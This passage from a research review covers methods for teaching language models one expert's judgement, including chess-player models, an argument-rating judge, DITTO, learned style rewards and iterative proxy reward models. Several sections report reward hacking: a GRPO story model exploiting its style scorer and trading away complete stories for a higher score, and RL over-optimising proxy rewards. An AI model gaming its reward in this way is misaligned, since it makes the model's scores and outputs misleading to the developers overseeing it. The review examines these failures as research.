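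They also tried the method on writing, using Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg as the known people. For 30 less prolific authors, they trained on samples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, less than the editor's fifty paragraphs. With 2,000 tokens, starting from similar authors gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 16.55, compared with 16.84 from training the original model directly. Prediction improved for 22 of the 30 authors and got slightly worse for the other eight. The researchers had chosen authors whom the original model predicted poorly, which favoured their method. Predicting an author's next word also tests style and subject matter more than judgement.

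### Matching moves or matching habits

Move accuracy counts a prediction as wrong even when the player might easily have made that choice. A model that always cuts an anecdote where the editor usually does therefore scores higher than one that cuts at random with the editor's frequency, because it agrees with the editor more often. However, it also cuts more of these anecdotes than the editor does, while the random model keeps the editor's overall rate.

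Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) encountered this conflict in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, when they modelled 16 leading players, including Fischer and Kasparov. They gave each player a new embedding in Maia-2 and kept the rest of the model fixed. They also tried adding a look-ahead search to choose moves.

To measure style, the researchers placed each move on a two-dimensional map according to the board before and after it. They divided the map into a 15 by 15 grid and compared how often the player's and the model's moves fell in each cell. The resulting divergence ranges from 0, for identical frequencies, to 1. Two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average and never by more than 0.069, while games by different players always differed by at least 0.101.

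| Model | Moves predicted, % | Average divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 45.0 | 0.159 |
| Trained on the player | 45.5 | 0.141 |
| Trained on the player, with search | 26.3 | 0.101 |

With search, the model matched far fewer of the player's moves but came closer to the player's overall pattern. Sogliuzzo and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of style, but they warn that search and board compression may have smoothed out differences between the distributions. The search version's average gap of 0.101 was also no smaller than the smallest gap between two different players.

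The style measure has the opposite weakness to accuracy, because it can miss errors in individual decisions. A model could cut the right number of anecdotes but choose the wrong ones every time. A fall in accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3% is a serious loss if the purpose is to predict what this person would do in a particular case, whatever happens to the overall pattern. A developer of the editor's model would want to use agreement on each draft as the main test of judgement and overall frequencies to check for exaggeration.

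### One researcher's ratings of arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied judgements that no program can check, whereas in chess a program can identify the good moves among a limited number of legal ones. They collected 951 critiques of texts on philosophy, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Emery Cooper, a researcher in these fields, rated 946 of them, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each.

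Raters gave every critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality:** how much damage it would do to the original text if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** the share of the critique that is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- **Dead weight:** the share that contributes nothing to the argument.
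- **Single issue:** whether it concentrates on one objection.
- **Overall:** its quality, starting from strength multiplied by centrality and then adjusted for insight, clarity and errors.

One text argues from two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline and claims to have derived an "ought" from facts alone. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Two raters scored this critique 0 overall and a third gave it 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique points out that the second premise commits us to doing whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, and the raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques are well written and sound plausible, so telling the strong one from the weak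 one requires judgement about the argument.

Cooper and colleagues measured agreement by combining the differences between two sets of scores into one distance, where 0 means identical ratings. They compared ratings from three other people and GPT-5 with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

| Rater | Critiques in common | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
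| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The researchers also had several raters rate 52 critiques and spend seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements in meetings. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After Cooper rechecked most of them, before any discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. Much of the initial difference therefore came from oversight rather than lasting disagreement. A model trained on the first ratings would also have been trained on these errors.

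Cooper could also see the best AI judges' ratings during the second look, though this seemed to help much less than the checking itself. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an early release, says that some critiques were rated several times by the same person. These repeats could be used to estimate a rater's consistency directly, but the researchers prompted some of them by looking for large disagreements with AI judges, which would make the rater look less consistent than usual.

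Cooper and colleagues list several weaknesses in the data. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising who wrote each one. Raters couldn't see the source but could often guess it. Many texts had only one critique or only bad ones, which leaves few useful comparisons. Some subjectivity also remained, mostly because raters understood the same text differently.

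The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques, and Cooper rated all but 16 of them (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the current score as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques have only one, and for most critiques the "average" is Cooper's rating alone.

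### Training a judge on a few hundred ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) used this dataset to train an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, with a rank-16 adapter. The model reads a text and a critique and then gives an overall rating as a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. The researchers take the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, as the rating. An expert can therefore teach the judge by giving ratings without explaining them.

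Training on the average alone would allow an odd solution. For a critique of middling quality, the model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers instead set a target probability for each digit, highest near the expert's rating and falling away on both sides in a bell curve. If $r$ is the expert's rating on the ten-digit scale, $\sigma$ is the width of the curve and $p_k$ is the model's probability for digit $k$, the loss has the form

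$$L=-\sum_{k=0}^{9} t_k\log p_k,\qquad t_k=\frac{e^{-(k-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9}e^{-(j-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

If, for illustration, the rating is 7 and the width is 1, the target gives 40% to the digit 7, 24% each to 6 and 8, and about 5% each to 5 and 9. A near miss then gets a much smaller penalty than a large one, which makes sense when the expert might have said 6 on another day.

The test compares how the model and the expert order pairs of critiques of the same text. If the orders match, the error is zero. If the model reverses the expert's order, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and in all five, three passes through the training set reduced the average error on held-out critiques. This closed about half the gap between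 the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

For one of the five splits, they also trained for twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of the shorter run's 343 because they held some back for validation.

| Test critiques | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Translated into Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer training cut the English error by about half. This was one run on one split, but it shows that a few hundred ratings can change a large model's evaluations considerably. Cooper and colleagues give a time of five to fifteen minutes per rating for short texts. At that rate, 262 ratings would take an editor 22 to 66 hours, or a few weeks of part-time work.

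To test whether the judge was only reacting to wording, the researchers also rewrote the critiques. The judge kept its improvement and gave the rewritten versions almost the same ratings as the originals. The Mandarin results were less consistent. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits, though the longer run suggests that more training might fix this. These tests make it unlikely that the judge had memorised particular phrases, but they can't rule out cues that survive rewriting and translation, such as how many objections a critique contains or how specific they are.

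### One person's judgement or a shared standard

The post about the judge identifies the source of the training ratings only as "our human expert". This is almost certainly Cooper, who rated nearly everything in the dataset. But a model trained on one person's ratings doesn't necessarily learn what is particular to that person.

Most of the improvement came from very weak critiques. On one test split, among critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model scored 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. The other raters would probably have rejected most of these critiques too, so a model could make this improvement by learning a standard that all the raters share. The model-written critiques were also unusually easy to overrate, because earlier AI judges had helped select them and had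 rated some too highly.

The agreement figures also suggest that personal taste explains little of the difference between raters beyond ordinary noise. On the 52 shared critiques, a model that gave exactly the group's final average would be 0.126 away from Cooper's first ratings. On the larger set of 209, Oesterheld was 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ. The raters may have agreed so closely because they were colleagues who worked from the same detailed rubric, and editors at rival magazines would surely agree less.

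Some real differences between the researchers remained. One text argues that a lack of money doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. A critique appeals to the intuition that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed them at birth are equally unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. After discussing the example, they still disagreed about how compelling it was. A judge that had learned Cooper's judgement should give the critique about 0.35, while one that had learned the shared standard should give it about 0.7.

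A proper test would resemble the identification test in chess. The researchers could train the judge on Cooper's ratings, then check whether it predicts Cooper's or Oesterheld's ratings better on held-out critiques that both rated, especially those where they differed widely. Training a second judge on Oesterheld's ratings of the same critiques would show whether any advantage depended on the person. The result would be imprecise because the two rated only about 200 critiques in common and had few large disagreements. Until someone runs such a test, the safest conclusion is that a few hundred ratings from one expert can teach a model to recognise bad arguments. Using that model as the reward model in RL may improve quality without preserving the expert's individual taste.

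The Dennett study was similarly ambiguous because the model could draw on positions he had already published. Chess offers the clearest evidence of individual judgement because each model predicted its own player better than it predicted other people.

### When nearly every example has the same answer

A record of decisions can also be too uniform to teach judgement. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to trade shares over 102 days while following one of three written personas: an overconfident investor, a loss-averse one and one who follows the crowd. Each day the model chose to buy, sell or hold, and holding left it with nothing at stake until the next day.

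Qwen3-8B was also trained on 2,202 examples covering all three personas. GPT-4.1-mini chose the correct action in each example, so the training data contained no real person's decisions. For the loss-averse investor, its labels were 813 holds, three buys and no sells. After supervised fine-tuning, the model always held when playing this investor, though its actions had been more varied when it had only read a description of the persona. The other two personas kept some variety after fine-tuning, which suggests that the unbalanced labels caused the model to always hold.

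This model would score very well on the usual measure, because always holding agrees with 813 of the 816 labels (99.6%). Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples did not prevent the problem. The model had learned to match the labels, but they contained almost no information about when a loss-averse investor would act.

The editor's fifty corrections could fail as a test in the same way if 49 of them shorten the draft. A model that always shortens would score 98% on similar drafts but miss the one decision that required judgement. The developer should therefore compare the model with a rule that always makes the editor's most common choice, and report accuracy separately for cuts, additions and paragraphs left alone. The test set may also need extra drafts that call for the rarer choices.

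## Experiments that turn an expert's few examples into a reward

No program can check whether our editor would approve of an edit, and the editor can't score every version the model writes during RL. So the developer has to build the reward from what the editor can supply, such as finished corrections or opinions on the model's attempts. The judge trained on ratings of arguments could in principle provide such a reward, but that study didn't include RL.

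### Treating the demonstrations as winners

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It assumes that the expert's response to an input is better than anything the model writes for it. Every response the model writes then yields a comparison that nobody has to label. The procedure has four steps:

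1. Train the model on the demonstrations with SFT, and stop before it has memorised them.
2. Have the model write ten responses to each demonstrated input.
3. Form pairs in which one response ranks above the other. In 70% of pairs, a demonstration ranks above a response from the latest version of the model. In 20%, a demonstration ranks above a response from an earlier version, and in 10%, a later version's response ranks above an earlier version's.
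4. Update the model on these pairs for ten steps, then return to step 2.

Shaikh and colleagues trained an adapter for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for 40 update steps, or about four rounds. With 50 corrections from our editor, each round would produce 500 new responses to compare.

The updates use direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an input $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

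$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss is the one used for InstructGPT's reward model, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Rearranging the formula for the KL-penalty optimum shows that this quantity equals the reward, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a given input. DITTO is therefore a form of preference optimisation and needs no separate reward model. It also never trains on a draft that the expert hasn't corrected, so it omits the stage in which RL trains the model on hundreds of new inputs.

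SFT raises the probability of the expert's words, while DITTO also lowers the probability of what the model writes instead. A stock phrase that the expert never uses becomes less likely each time the model produces it in an output that is ranked below the expert's text.

### How well DITTO works

The researchers tested DITTO on 20 writers, training it on seven texts from each. Ten were students writing emails and blog posts, and ten were journalists. GPT-4 read a real text by one of the writers and chose which of two imitations was closer to it.

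They also recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students, to write emails. Each person supplied two demonstrations for each of two tasks, usually by rewriting a GPT-4 draft, and then made 20 blind choices between emails written for two new tasks. The table shows each method's average win rate, in percent, against the other methods.

| Method | Students | Journalists | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
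| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| SFT alone | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user wrote | not tested | not tested | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

The user study is the best evidence here for our editor's case, because real people supplied four demonstrations each and judged the results on new inputs. But they chose the email they preferred, which may not be the one that sounded most like them. An email to a colleague also involves fewer difficult decisions than an edit.

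In another test, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and labelled the better email in each of 500 pairs written by the model. Training on the 500 labels did not match using DITTO with the four demonstrations. If neither email in a pair sounds like the person, picking the better one gives little information about how the person writes. Even when the emails came from a model already trained on the demonstrations with SFT, matching DITTO took more than 500 labels. The test used only one person's emails, but it suggests that an editor's time is better spent correcting drafts than choosing between bad ones.

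Compared with one demonstration, three raised DITTO's win rate by about 12%, and seven raised it by only about 15%. Four rounds gave a win rate almost a third higher than one round did, but performance fell after more than six, probably because of overfitting. DITTO also damaged other abilities. A model trained on one student's writing solved 13% of a set of coding problems, down from 31%, and some of the models replied that they had no idea how to write code. Switching off the adapter for coding requests restored the original score.

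The method's assumption becomes less accurate as the model improves. If the model makes the same cut our editor would have made but words one sentence differently, the update still treats its version as the worse one. A pair also doesn't show which difference matters. Suppose the editor's version drops an anecdote and uses short sentences, while the model's version keeps the anecdote and uses long ones. The model can reduce the training loss just by learning to write short sentences, even if it learns nothing about anecdotes.

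Later work makes DITTO's imitations look less impressive. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used the same two collections and asked GPT-4o to choose between DITTO's text and the writer's own. It chose DITTO's 25% of the time for the students and 10% for the journalists. Claude 3 Sonnet, with the demonstrations placed in its prompt, beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons for the students and 86.5% for the journalists. Claude 3 Sonnet is a much stronger model than the Mistral one, so these results don't show that prompting is the better method, but they do mean that a developer with seven examples should try a good prompt first.

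Cho and colleagues' own method also learns from the model's failures, but without changing its weights. The model imitates a demonstration, explains how its attempt differs from the real text, and adds both the attempt and the explanation to its prompt. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the judge chose the result over the writer's own text 54.5% of the time for the students and 57% for the journalists. Nobody can write more like a person than that person does, so the judge can't usefully measure improvement above 50%. RL that used such a judge as its reward would still push the model to score higher.

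### A reward for sounding like Mark Twain

A separate reward model can score responses to inputs the expert never saw. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes a way to train one from demonstrations alone. A critic learns to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's, while RL trains the model to produce answers that the critic classifies as the expert's. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT amounts to learning a reward for each token, which a developer can extract from the trained model and use for RL.

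Rewards learned from demonstrations can work well on tasks where answers are right or wrong. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RL on a learned reward beat SFT by 14 to 16 percentage points on school maths problems for three models. On tests of general knowledge and medical reasoning, it ranged from 3.9 points worse than SFT to 1.7 points better. Researchers can use correct answers to check whether the learned reward is any good, but they would have no correct answers to use for our editor's model.

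In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) tried to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write new stories of about 1,500 words in the style of *Huckleberry Finn*. They built the reward from a program that measures how similar two texts are.

Off-the-shelf programs of this kind barely distinguished one author from another. The one Liu and colleagues chose gave excerpts by the same author an average similarity of 0.480 and excerpts by different authors 0.477. To improve it, they had a language model, Gemma 3, replace between 10% and 80% of the sentences in excerpts from 161 books by 84 authors. If Gemma 3 replaced 30% of an excerpt, the target similarity to an excerpt from another book by that author was 0.7. The target for pairs by different authors was 0. After training on 65,000 pairs, the program gave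 an average similarity of 0.628 for the same author and 0.048 for different authors.

This method makes graded examples easy to produce, but one model, Gemma, wrote all the replacement sentences, so the scorer may have learned to mark down text that sounds like Gemma as well as text that doesn't sound like the author. Liu and colleagues rejected the scorer that separated authors most sharply because it rarely gave a reward above 0.2 in early runs. As the theory predicts, RL made better progress with a scorer that gave more partial credit.

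SFT came before RL, but the SFT data contained no Twain. It came from 40,000 stories that a larger Qwen model had written in response to 50 ordinary prompts, and was meant to teach general storytelling. Twain's style came from the reward, from prompts that asked for it by name, and from whatever the model already knew about Twain. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether RL preserves a style the model learned through SFT.

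The RL reward was 60% style, 30% a language model's rating of the story, and 10% completeness, which measured whether the story reached its target length and ended with a whole sentence. On ten test prompts, the trained model compared with GPT-4o as follows.

| Model | Style | Story quality | Completeness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with GRPO | 0.628 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.676 |
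| GPT-4o | 0.510 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 0.633 |

The trained model had the highest style score of the six models tested, but more of its stories stopped short or broke off. Because of how the reward was weighted, this trade could still raise the total. Breaking off in mid-sentence halves the completeness score, which lowers the total reward by at most 0.05, and a style score only 0.083 higher offsets that loss. The style scores also varied widely from story to story, with a standard deviation of 0.336 compared with 0.194 for GPT-4o, so some stories must have been far less convincing than average.

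A more serious weakness is that the same scorer served as both the reward and the test. A model trained to raise a score will usually score higher on it than models that were not, and no human reader checked whether the stories sounded like Twain. Liu and colleagues saw the model exploit the scorer when the KL penalty coefficient fell below 0.04, but their final run used 0.035, with smaller steps to keep training stable. Without an independent measure of style, they could not tell when a higher score stopped meaning a better imitation.

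Developers can add safeguards against failures they anticipate. *StoryLens* (2026) uses SFT and then GRPO to train a model to rewrite stories for one user's tastes, with a reward model that scores how well each rewrite fits them. It adds a penalty when the rewrite is less than 0.7 or more than 1.3 times as long as the original, since RL might otherwise push the model toward extreme lengths that score well. The same penalty would apply if our editor's model cut a bloated paragraph in half, even if the editor would have made the same cut.

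### Going back to the expert during training

Any reward model mistakenly scores some responses highly, and RL reinforces these along with the good ones. Early in training, the score and the actual quality of the responses usually rise together. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the quality falls.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, deal with this by returning to the expert repeatedly. They train the model by RL against a proxy reward model and stop when over-optimisation sets in. The expert then comments on the model's latest responses, the researchers use those comments to update the proxy, and RL resumes. To detect over-optimisation, they periodically have the expert grade about 100 new responses. When they fine-tuned the proxy, they instead updated it at fixed intervals because this was more robust.

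The "expert" was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. For each response, the expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. The proxy started as a copy of the model in training. The experiment did not include SFT on the expert's own stories or plans, so it tests the reward but not the demonstrations.

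Ye and Benton report results as the *performance gap recovered*. If S is the expert's average score, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{max}}-S_{\text{start}}}$$

The maximum comes from direct training, in which the expert itself scores every response during RL. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories means gaining about 31 points. The table shows the gap recovered and, where reported, how many times fewer gradings the method needed than direct training.

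| What the proxy received | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics or graded examples in its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a larger set of critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

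Changing the proxy's prompt took little effort but soon stopped helping, with most of the improvement coming in the first round. For experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Haiku's judgements may already have been close to Opus's, since Anthropic trained both models. A human editor's taste would probably differ more from the proxy's at the start.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but even the smallest run on stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At five minutes a critique, the first batch alone would take our editor 250 hours. Starting with a few dozen critiques might do harm, because fine-tuning on a small number lowered the proxy's agreement with the expert. The judge of arguments improved after a few hundred ratings, perhaps because it was a larger model and only had to learn to produce a digit.

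Ye and Benton also showed why feedback has to be collected as the model trains. After a full run on stories, they restarted RL from the original model with proxies saved from different rounds. The first-round proxy, trained only on the original model's stories, failed to recover the whole gap. The second- and third-round proxies, also trained on stories from partly trained models, recovered all of it. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of RL. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps, when the model was writing stories unlike any the first proxy had been trained on.

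An editor's ratings of the first model's edits may therefore not be enough to judge its later edits. Once the model learns through RL a new way to score well on the proxy, the editor has to see examples of it and say what is wrong.

### Why critiques made a better reward than scores

Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the scores alone, with as much data as in the largest critique run. Each update brought this proxy back into agreement with the expert, but over-optimisation began within 200 steps after every update, and the agreement collapsed again as RL continued. The proxy trained on critiques went 800 steps between updates and recovered the full gap.

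A score alone has too many possible explanations. If our editor gives 40 out of 100 to an edit that keeps a charming anecdote in a long paragraph, a proxy could learn that long paragraphs are bad. That rule would predict many of the editor's other scores correctly, but it would fail once RL produced short paragraphs that kept every anecdote. A critique explaining that the anecdote delays the argument would rule out that mistake. In another run, Ye and Benton gave the proxy the critiques without the scores, and it did as well as a proxy given both for the same number of gradings. So an editor might be able to explain what is wrong with each edit without scoring it.

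The proxy trained on critiques also wrote a critique before scoring, whereas the other produced a score immediately. The improvement may have come from writing a critique first, regardless of what the training data contained.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give some reason to doubt that explanation. They trained judge models to pick the better of two stories, then used the judges' choices to train other models by DPO. A larger model trained on Reddit votes served as the reference for quality. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained on the choices of judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings.

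After training, one judge that reasoned first matched the reference on 83.2% of the fixed pairs, up from 60.0%. The model trained with this judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale for such ratings, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. At the step where the rating was 501, a model trained with the original, less accurate judge was rated 542.

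The judges in this study learned to reason through RL that rewarded correct verdicts, so nothing tied their reasoning to an expert's reasons, whereas Ye and Benton's proxies copied the expert's critiques. This difference could explain why the results conflict, but so could several others, including how the writer was trained. The reference also answered immediately, so it may have shared blind spots with the judges that answered immediately. A limited follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive.

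Both studies suggest that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in RL. The model that judges arguments did well on held-out critiques, but nobody wrote those critiques to get a high score from it. RL against this judge would train a model to write critiques that score highly.

### What each method takes from the expert

| | Shaikh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ye and Benton |
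|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the expert | How the expert's texts differ from the model's | Which texts resemble the author's | What the expert criticises in the model's work |
| Material | 4 to 7 demonstrations | One novel, plus 161 books to train the scorer | Thousands of critiques |
| Onset of over-optimisation | Decline after more than six rounds | Exploitation seen at a weak KL penalty, with no independent test | Within 200 steps with scores alone, later with critiques |

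The points at which decline began aren't directly comparable. DITTO has no separate score to over-optimise, and its decline looks more like ordinary overfitting to a few texts. Ye and Benton's story experiments used no KL penalty, which probably made over-optimisation start earlier.

DITTO is the only one of these methods that anyone has tried with a handful of examples from a real person. Liu and colleagues' scorer compares 1,500-word excerpts, and our editor's fifty paragraphs would fill barely three of them. DITTO, however, learns only from the finished texts, so it has to infer why the editor's version differs from the model's. Critiques supply the reason and can cover any new draft, but they would take more time than most editors would give.

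### How an incomplete reward can undo the copy

Suppose SFT has taught the model to cut irrelevant anecdotes 70% of the time, as our editor would. The developer then trains a reward model that gives higher scores for clear sentences and vivid detail but hasn't been trained to score relevance. Anecdotes tend to be vivid, so keeping one might raise the score by 0.5. By the KL-penalty formula, RL then lowers the rate of cutting to 46% at β = 0.5, and to less than 2% at β = 0.1. If keeping an anecdote had no effect on the score, the rate would stay at 70%.

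A gap in the reward is dangerous mainly when the missing part of the editor's judgement conflicts with something the reward measures. Such conflicts are common in editing, where most cuts sacrifice something good for something better. The stories in Twain's style had a similar problem because their reward included completeness but gave it too little weight to protect it.

The developer could easily miss the change. If one draft in ten contains an irrelevant anecdote, a reward model that misjudges all of those drafts can still match the editor's judgment on the other 90%. RL then repeats the mistake on every draft with such an anecdote. The prose may even improve, because the reward model judges clear sentences correctly.

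More RL with a corrected reward may not restore the model's earlier judgement. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so they kept checking for it during training. In our example, the model now cuts fewer than 2% of irrelevant anecdotes, so the corrected reward will seldom have a cut to reinforce. The developer would probably do better to restart RL from an earlier checkpoint or from the SFT model.

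## Building a model for one person

A developer can build a model of one person without running RL or changing any weights. The easiest option is to put instructions and examples in the prompt, perhaps with stored notes about the person. A newer method adjusts the next-token probabilities as the model generates text. Training a personal adapter takes more work, and following it with RL takes the most.

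### Examples and failed attempts in the prompt

Instructions alone seem to convey very little of a person's style. Cho and colleagues used a program to search for the best general instruction, and it found sensible advice such as using simple sentences and easy vocabulary. Texts generated with that advice never beat the writers' own in a comparison of style.

Examples worked much better, and the paper's own method, Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning (TICL), makes each example more useful by adding the model's failed imitations and explanations of them to the prompt. TICL starts with seven texts by one person. The model imitates each text in turn, with others in the prompt as examples, and decides whether its attempt is close enough. Only the failures go into the prompt. The method goes through the seven texts four times and uses two more texts to choose the best version of the prompt.

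The table shows how often, in percent, a GPT-4o judge found the model's text closer to a student's style than the student's own text.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| With the student's texts | 21.0 | 43.5 |
| With failed attempts but no explanations | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| Full method | 31.0 | 54.5 |
| Full prompt developed with the other model | 18.3 | 42.5 |

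The explanations account for about three quarters of the improvement over plain examples. With the explanations, GPT-4o wrote "additionally" and "therefore" less often and "so why" and "honestly" more often. Smaller models didn't benefit, because they kept imitating the attempts they were told to avoid.

Two features of the test limit what it implies for our editor. Cho and colleagues kept only the writers whom the judge could identify most reliably, so people with less consistent styles may be harder to imitate. The judge also compared only style, so when students argued about controversial subjects, as many did, a model could have won while taking the opposite side from the student.

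Stored memory automatically adds notes or past documents to the prompt. A note that the editor dislikes opening adverbs is easy to store and use. A precedent for cutting an anecdote is harder to use, because the software has to match an old gardening column to a new piece on monetary policy that raises the same problem. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* lists finding the most relevant material as a weakness of such systems.

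### Adjusting the output instead of the weights

SFT changes a model's weights, which changes its logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces WFT, a method that estimates how SFT would change the logits and adds that change directly. WFT first runs the unchanged model over the person's writing. At each position $s$, it computes a residual $r_s$ by subtracting the model's probability for each token from 1 if the person wrote that token and from 0 otherwise. If the model gave the person's token a probability of 0.2, the residual for that token is 0.8.

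Each residual shows how to correct the model's prediction at one point in an old text. To use it at position $t$ in a new text, WFT needs to know how far a correction in one place should carry over to the other:

$$z_t' = z_t + \eta\sum_s M_{t\leftarrow s}\,r_s$$

Here $z_t$ holds the original logits, $\eta$ is the step size, and $M_{t\leftarrow s}$ converts a correction at $s$ into a correction at $t$. To estimate $M$, WFT runs the model ten times on both texts with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the two sets of logits rise and fall together, they probably depend on the same weights, so training on the old text would also have changed the prediction in the new one. For a single token, $M$ is roughly the slope of a line fitted through the ten pairs of logits. If the token's logit rises by 0.5 in the new text whenever it rises by 1 in the old one, half the correction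 carries over.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on research paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets. The scores below measure word overlap with what the person wrote, averaged over the three tasks. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the author's texts in the prompt | 0.271 | 0.198 |
| SFT on the author's texts | 0.321 | 0.259 |
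| WFT | 0.335 | 0.287 |

WFT beat SFT on average, although SFT did better on paper titles with Qwen. Zhang and colleagues estimate that on that task WFT used less than 7% of the computation SFT needed for a similar score. Two people compared 50 pairs of outputs for style and preferred WFT's in 31, but chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable to WFT about 6% of the time.

The table also gives a rare direct comparison between prompting and a separate SFT run for each author, and SFT scored clearly higher. But the prompt contained only five texts, while SFT on paper titles used 50 from each author, so the extra text may explain much of the difference. When WFT used only a quarter of its usual text, its average score with Qwen fell from 0.335 to 0.288, not far above prompting.

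In a long edit, WFT's correction depends on the text written so far, so the model has to repeat part of the calculation as it writes, whereas SFT adds no computation after training. WFT also needs complete logits and control over dropout, which commercial services rarely provide. Nobody has tested WFT on anything longer than a tweet, so it is unknown whether it would affect what an editor's model cuts.

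### When to train an adapter, and when to add RL

The strongest evidence for changing the weights comes from the study of famous novelists, but those models learned from whole books. With little data, changing the weights can hurt, as it did for chess players with 1,000 games, unless the developer also has records from similar people, as Maia4All did. An adapter for our editor is therefore worth using only if it outperforms a good prompt that contains the same texts.

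RL also requires a reward that reflects this editor's decisions, and a developer who can't build one should stop at the adapter.

### Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) proposes a much more ambitious personal model. A guardian angel would emulate one user's personality, values and preferences, then direct other AI agents and screen messages for scams for that user. The user would spend the day answering a few hard questions about what is worth doing. Gwern revised the essay in June 2026 and gives it a confidence rating of "possible".

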